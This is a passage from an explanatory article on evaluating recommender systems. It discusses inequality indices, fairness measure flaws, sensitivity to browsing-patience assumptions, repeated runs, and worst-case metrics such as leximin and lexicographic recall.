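$$A_\varepsilon = 1-\frac{\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}}{\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i}$$

The index is 0 when everyone has the same amount. The parameter ε expresses how much the decision-maker dislikes inequality, and a higher value gives more weight to the people at the bottom. To judge an outcome as a whole, Saint-Jacques and colleagues multiply the total by (1 − A). The average cancels out, which leaves

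$$N\left(\frac{1}{N}\sum_i x_i^{1-\varepsilon}\right)^{1/(1-\varepsilon)}$$

For ε below 1, this rises whenever anyone gains and nobody loses. With ε at 0.5, the three users who all score 0.5 are worth 1.5, and the outcome in which one of them has 0.6 is worth about 1.597. The improvement now wins. (If ε is 1 or more, a single user with a score of zero makes the whole expression zero, which would be a nuisance for recommender metrics.)

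This answer doesn't depend on the Atkinson index. Total × (1 − Gini) also never falls when somebody gains, because it is proportional to the average, over all pairs of users, of the lower score in the pair. The levelling-down objection is therefore a problem for using an inequality measure alone, but not for judgments that also take the total into account.

To choose ε, Saint-Jacques and colleagues ask decision-makers to imagine a site that expects a million visits a week, 95% of them from half of its members. Engineers can change the split to 70/30, but the total will fall. The decision-makers are asked for the lowest total they would accept in exchange. Someone who would accept about 750,000 visits, but no fewer, has an ε of 0.5. Any decision about a trade-off between total benefit and equality involves some answer to this question.

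In its regular monitoring, LinkedIn looked at changes in the index itself. Each month a team picked the experiments with the largest effects on inequality and discussed them with the people who ran them. Some changes that left the average untouched helped some members and hurt others, and LinkedIn cancelled one such feature. But an alert based on the index can also go off when everyone gains and the most active members gain most. Conversely, inequality in engagement fell when LinkedIn bundled notifications together, because the change mainly affected its most active members. If they simply visited less, that is levelling down, although they may have been glad of fewer interruptions.

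### Flaws in the measures themselves

Many published fairness scores are also hard to interpret because of basic problems with the measures. Rampisela (2025), in *Offline Evaluation Measures of Fairness in Recommender Systems*, a doctoral thesis that appeared online in 2026, examined measures of fairness for users and for items. For some, nobody had worked out which recommendations would produce the fairest or the least fair score. Others are undefined in certain cases because they involve division by zero. Some have a theoretical best or worst score that no real set of recommendations can reach.

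The last problem is easy to reproduce with the Gini coefficient. Suppose ten users each get a list of ten films from a catalogue of 1,000, and you count how often each film appears. There are only 100 places, so at least 900 films never appear. The most equal result possible therefore has a Gini coefficient of 0.9, which looks very unequal if you expect a fair system to score near 0. This matters less in a comparison like the one between IKNN and IALS, because both systems fill the same number of places from the same catalogue. Rampisela corrects several of the flaws, though some can't be fixed, and recommends when to use each measure.

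### Weighing users against producers

In the case study, IALS is better for women, no worse on average for men, and better at spreading exposure among films, so the developers don't have to decide how much user benefit to give up for fairer exposure. If IKNN had served users better and IALS had treated producers better, the developers couldn't have chosen between them from the reported scores. Ekstrand and colleagues point out that RBP and the expected-exposure loss are not directly comparable, even though both use the same model of browsing. An RBP gain of 0.004 and a fall of 0.07 in squared distance have no common unit.

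LinkedIn's question about visits doesn't solve this, since it trades visits for a more equal distribution of visits. Rampisela's thesis offers a partial solution by measuring how far a system is from the Pareto frontier, the set of results where neither fairness nor relevance can improve without reducing the other. A system well short of the frontier could do better on both. Once a system is on it, any further choice depends on how much weight each side deserves.

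Burke, Adomavicius and colleagues (2025), in *De-centering the (Traditional) User*, think researchers should first find out what the affected people value, then derive metrics from that. Their article, which grew out of the May 2024 seminar on recommender evaluation, also covers people other than users and producers. In music streaming, songwriters earn royalties when a service recommends someone else's recording of their song, and concert venues depend on which artists listeners discover. The streaming company also has its own interests, and may make more money by promoting established stars at the expense of artists still looking for an audience.

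Asking these people would give researchers better measures than exposure alone, but it wouldn't establish how to weigh one group's benefits against another's, because musicians and listeners would probably disagree about what a place in a playlist is worth. It would also require data that researchers rarely have. Burke and colleagues note that the usual datasets contain little or nothing about anyone except the users, so even finding out how revenue is divided among artists normally requires a separate investigation.

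## Robustness: worst-served users, changed assumptions and repeated runs

The case for testing IALS on live users also depends on whether its advantages would hold under a different assumption about how people browse, or a different random split of the data. Researchers call a result robust if it holds under such changes. They also call a system robust if it serves its worst-off users tolerably well. The two meanings are separate, since a system could fail the same tenth of its users in every run.

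### Changing the patience parameter

If patience in the case study is 0.5 instead of 0.8, the existing system, IKNN, leads its replacement, IALS, by a significant margin of 0.052 to 0.045 (p = 0.030). At 0.8, IALS has a nearly significant lead, so a developer's choice between the two values would change which system appeared better. Ekstrand and colleagues recalculate both means over the whole range of patience values and find that IALS leads only above about 0.72.

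That threshold is easier to judge as a number of films. RBP's imagined user looks at 1/(1 − γ) films on average, which is 2 at a patience of 0.5, about 3.6 at 0.72 and 5 at 0.8. The choice between the systems therefore depends on whether people look at more or fewer than about 3.6 films, which a company could roughly estimate from its own logs.

A researcher without such logs can describe their uncertainty with a prior, a probability distribution over the values that patience might take. Ekstrand and colleagues use a Beta(5, 2) distribution, whose density is

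$$f(\gamma) = 30\,\gamma^4(1-\gamma)$$

The prior peaks at 0.8 and has a long tail towards impatience. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz work out how each system's mean score varies under this prior, and conclude that IALS does at least as well as IKNN over most of the probability.

That conclusion overstates the case for IALS. The probability that patience is below x is 6x⁵ − 5x⁶, which is 0.46 at the crossover of 0.72, so IALS has only about a 54% chance of winning. A narrower prior with the same peak, Beta(9, 3), would raise this to 63%. Neither figure accounts for the size of each system's lead, and IKNN's lead at 0.5 is larger than IALS's at 0.8. Ekstrand and colleagues say they chose the prior purely for illustration, and the method is sound if the prior is based on real evidence about patience. But each calculation still gives every user the same patience, so the method doesn't address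 their own complaint that metrics treat users as interchangeable.

The result for women is much less sensitive. IALS narrows the gender gap across a range of patience values.

### Fifty runs

Ekstrand and colleagues also ran the whole experiment 50 times, with new data splits and new starting values for training. IALS's overall advantage in mean RBP was unstable. The improvement for women and the narrowing of the gap looked stable, although men may do slightly worse under IALS in some runs.

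The instability could mean that the first run overstated IALS's advantage. If the true advantage were as large as in that run, chance differences in the choice of test users would put IKNN ahead in only about 4% of runs, or two out of 50. Ekstrand and colleagues judge stability by eye from plots of the means and don't count the reversals, so it is hard to say how far off the first run was.

The 50 repeated runs are better evidence for the women's result than the original p-value of 0.0134. A fluke of one data split would be unlikely to recur in most of 50 splits, so the repetitions reduce the concern that the result came from testing many subgroups. They don't eliminate it, because every run uses the same MovieLens logs. If the women who rate films on MovieLens have unusual tastes, all 50 runs will reflect that.

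Ekstrand and colleagues still lean towards a live A/B test, and ask whether longer training would make the improvement steadier. Leaning towards the test seems right, because the company is deciding only whether to run it and can stop it if the results are bad.

### Putting the worst-served user first

More runs and better guesses about users' patience would make the mean more trustworthy, but it would still only measure average benefit. Diaz (2024) argues in *Pessimistic Evaluation* that anyone who ranks systems by their means has adopted average utilitarianism, the view that the best outcome is the one with the highest average benefit.

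Diaz's alternative comes from the philosopher John Rawls. Rawls argued that people choosing between two arrangements, without knowing whose place they would occupy, would choose the one in which the worst-off person does better. This rule is called the difference principle. Diaz thinks it suits search and recommendation because librarians' codes of ethics often include a principle of equal access. The thought experiment doesn't settle the matter, because the economist John Harsanyi started from a similar one and concluded that people would choose the arrangement with the highest average.

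Comparing systems by their lowest score, the most obvious way to apply the difference principle, usually produces a tie because most systems give at least one person nothing. In the passage-ranking task of TREC's 2021 Deep Learning track, 83% of the entries tied on their worst nDCG score.

The plain minimum also lacks the Pareto property, which means ranking a system higher if it makes someone better off and nobody worse off. Scores of (1, 0.9, 0.1) are better than (1, 0.8, 0.1) in this sense, but the minimum is 0.1 in both cases. The median lacks the property too, and it can be unaffected by changes for the worst-off users, whom the difference principle is meant to protect. If three users score 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9, and a new system raises the lowest score to 0.4, the median stays at 0.5.

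Leximin, which the economist Amartya Sen introduced in 1970, fixes both problems. You sort each system's scores from lowest to highest and compare the lowest scores. If they tie, you compare the second lowest, and so on up the list. The first difference decides:

$$A \succ B \iff a_{(j)} > b_{(j)} \ \text{ at the smallest } j \text{ where } a_{(j)} \neq b_{(j)}$$

If two systems score (1, 0.9, 0.1) and (1, 0.8, 0.1), their lowest scores tie, so leximin compares the middle scores and ranks the first system higher. If they score (1, 0, 0) and (0.3, 0.3, 0.3), leximin ranks the second system higher because its lowest score is 0.3 rather than 0, although the first has the higher mean, 0.333 against 0.3.

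### Older measures of robustness

Search researchers were already measuring how systems handle difficult queries. The TREC Robust track of 2004 used the geometric mean, which multiplies the n scores together and takes the nth root. One very low score pulls it down sharply. Scores of (1, 0.9, 0.1) have a geometric mean of 0.45, lower than the 0.5 for (0.5, 0.5, 0.5), although their ordinary mean is higher. But 0.45 is still higher than the 0.25 for (0.25, 0.25, 0.25), whose worst-off user is better served, so the geometric mean is a compromise between the average and the worst case. Because a single zero would make the whole product zero, the track replaced zeros with an arbitrary small value, 0.00001.

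The same track reported the share of queries with at least one relevant result in the top ten, and a measure of performance on the worst quarter of queries. Neither measure has the Pareto property, because some improvements leave it unchanged. Of the eight rules that Diaz compares, only leximin both has that property and always gives priority to the worst-off.

Another approach protects people from losing what they already have. Lidan Wang and colleagues, who devised the helped-hurt histogram, average users' gains and losses separately and multiply the losses by 1 + α. If, for example, three of ten users gain 0.5 and seven lose 0.1, the average gain across all ten users is 0.15 and the average loss is 0.07, so the new system is worth adopting only if α is below about 1.14. Diaz makes this measure treat the two systems symmetrically and shows that it then ranks them exactly as the mean does.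 But the asymmetry is the reason to use the measure when a company is deciding whether to replace a system people already use.

### Does leximin change the ranking?

Diaz ranked systems by leximin and by the mean on 24 TREC collections and three recommendation datasets, using average precision as the score. Kendall's τ measures how well two rankings agree, from −1 if one is the reverse of the other to 1 if they are identical. Without ties, it equals the share of pairs in the same order minus the share in opposite orders.

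| Dataset | Systems | τ between leximin and mean | Pairs in opposite orders |
|---|---|---|---|
| Robust 2004 (search) | 110 | 0.474 | about 26% |
| MovieLens (films) | 21 | 0.676 | 34 of 210 |
| BeerAdvocate (beers) | 21 | 0.771 | 24 of 210 |
| LibraryThing (books) | 21 | 0.914 | 9 of 210 |

The choice of rule matters for search. In the TREC tracks that Diaz plots, one system drops from sixth by the mean to 36th by leximin, and another rises from 31st to ninth. The choice matters less for recommenders, and hardly at all on LibraryThing, where even a ranking that starts from the best-served users has a τ of 0.838 with leximin. The better recommenders on LibraryThing therefore seem to be better for nearly everyone.

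On the recommendation data, leximin may also amount to counting the users who score zero. All 21 recommenders tie on the plain minimum in each of the three datasets, as you would expect if each leaves some users with a score of zero. Suppose 300 users score zero under system A and 310 under system B. The lowest 300 scores tie, and the 301st is positive under A but zero under B, so leximin ranks A higher whatever the other users' scores are. A researcher could get the same result by reporting the share of users who receive nothing useful, which is easier to explain.

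### One unlucky user

Leximin is more fragile when nobody scores exactly zero. In the case study, both IALS and IKNN place at least one held-out film in every user's list of 1,000. Suppose the worst-served user's first held-out film is in 700th place under IALS and 690th under IKNN. Leximin would rank IKNN higher because of an RBP difference smaller than 10⁻⁶⁷. If the developers cut the lists to twenty films, leximin would rank IALS higher because it gives fewer users a score of zero. Leximin needs some sort of threshold or rounding before anyone relies on it, because differences this small can reverse the ranking.

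Individual scores are noisy, so the worst-served user may also have been unlucky in which films the experimenter hid. A researcher can't easily put a confidence interval on the lowest score. The lowest score tends to fall as the number of test users grows, and the bootstrap doesn't help much because about 63% of the resamples contain the same worst user.

Diaz accepts that leximin isn't a statistical method by definition, and suggests smoothing it. The smoothed version compares the total for the k worst-served users rather than one user at a time, and moves this window up by one user if there is a tie. When k is 1 this is ordinary leximin, and when k covers everyone it is equivalent to comparing means. With k at 2, (0.25, 0.25, 0) beats (0.1, 0.1, 0.1), because its two lowest scores add up to 0.25 rather than 0.2. Smoothing reduces the influence of a single outlier, but it can also rank a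 result that leaves one user with nothing above one that gives every user something.

On data with many zeros, the system with fewer zeros still ranks higher after smoothing as long as the window size k is no larger than that system's number of zeros. For the twenty-film lists in the case study, k would have to exceed about 480, the number of users who get nothing from IALS, before smoothing could change the result.

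Leximin can also sacrifice large benefits for other users to give the worst-served user a small improvement. It ranks (0.11, 0.11, 0.11) above (0.9, 0.9, 0.1). Like the mean, it hides most of the distribution, because it ranks one system above another without showing how large the difference is or how many people it affects. Ekstrand, Carterette and Diaz had asked evaluators to report much more than that.

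Diaz thinks leximin should complement the mean rather than replace it. He thinks the mean may be more appropriate for a company that wants to maximize engagement, and leximin for a service that aims at equal access. Using both is sensible because, when the two disagree, researchers know to look at the full distribution. Leximin could also help with tuning, because researchers can use it to pick the better of two combinations of settings without producing a score.

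### Different people behind the same request

The discussion so far assumes that each request has one correct score, but people who make the same request can want different things. Two people who have watched *Jaws* and *Piranha* have the same history on a film service, though one may want more horror set at sea and the other more horror from the 1970s. In *Recall, Robustness, and Lexicographic Evaluation*, Diaz, Ekstrand and Mitra (2023) ask how well a list serves the worst-off of the people who might have made the request. The final version appeared in a journal in July 2025.

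They treat every non-empty selection from the relevant items as a possible user. With five held-out films there are 2⁵ − 1, or 31, such users, from people who want just one of the films to someone who wants all five. Under RBP and most other common metrics, the worst-off user wants only the lowest-ranked of the five, so the worst case depends entirely on that film's position.

Lexicographic recall, or lexirecall, applies leximin to these possible users. Diaz and colleagues prove that comparing the positions of the relevant items gives the same answer as scoring all 31 users. The list whose last relevant item ranks higher wins, and if those positions tie, the second-to-last items decide. Relevant items missing from a list count as if they were at the bottom of the catalogue. The list with more relevant items therefore wins, and positions matter only when both lists contain the same number.

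This gives recall a clearer purpose. Justin Zobel, Alistair Moffat and Laurence Park called recall "indefensible" as a measure for ranked results, in an essay discussed in The Noisy Channel's *In Defense of Recall* (2009). Diaz and colleagues reply that recall measures how well a list serves someone who needs to find everything relevant, such as a patent examiner. It makes less sense for choosing tonight's film. If one list has relevant films in positions 1, 2 and 90, and another has them in positions 40, 50 and 60, lexirecall ranks the second higher, though most people would prefer the first.

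The approach also gives a new reason to shuffle equally relevant items. Under a fixed order, anyone who wants only a lower-ranked item is always worse off. Diaz and colleagues prove that randomly shuffling the relevant items gives the worst-off possible user an expected result at least as good as any fixed order.

They compare whole systems by counting the requests on which each one wins and testing whether the split could be due to chance. This protects the worst-off possible user within each request but not the worst-off request, since a system could win on 60% of requests and do terribly on the rest.

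Lexirecall's main practical advantage is that it rarely results in a tie between two rankings. Diaz and colleagues calculated how often two random orderings of a million items would tie if ten were relevant. Recall in the top 1,000 ties 98% of the time, because most random orderings have no relevant items there, while lexirecall practically never does. With fifty relevant items, recall still ties 91% of the time. Real systems put relevant items near the top, so recall ties much less often for them, but still more often than lexirecall. Lexirecall also yielded more statistically significant differences between systems than standard recall measures did when lists were longer than 1,000 items. This advantage faded with shorter lists, which are what most recommenders show.

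Diaz and colleagues then deleted relevance labels at random to test whether each measure would still rank the same lists higher. On search data, lexirecall held up about as well as average precision and nDCG. On recommendation data, the standard recall measures did as well as lexirecall or better. They suspect that this is an artefact of ties, since recall separates lists only in the easier cases. That is plausible, but the claim that lexirecall is more stable is still better supported for search than for recommenders.

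Recommendation logs are poorly suited to testing a worst-case measure. The Amazon datasets in the experiment average only 2.3 to 3.1 relevant items per user. When a user has just one relevant item, there is only one possible user to consider, so the worst-off and best-off possible users are the same. The logs also leave out anyone who wanted something the original user never found. Diaz and colleagues call for better ways to identify relevant items, because a worst-case measure can't protect people whose wishes are missing from the data.
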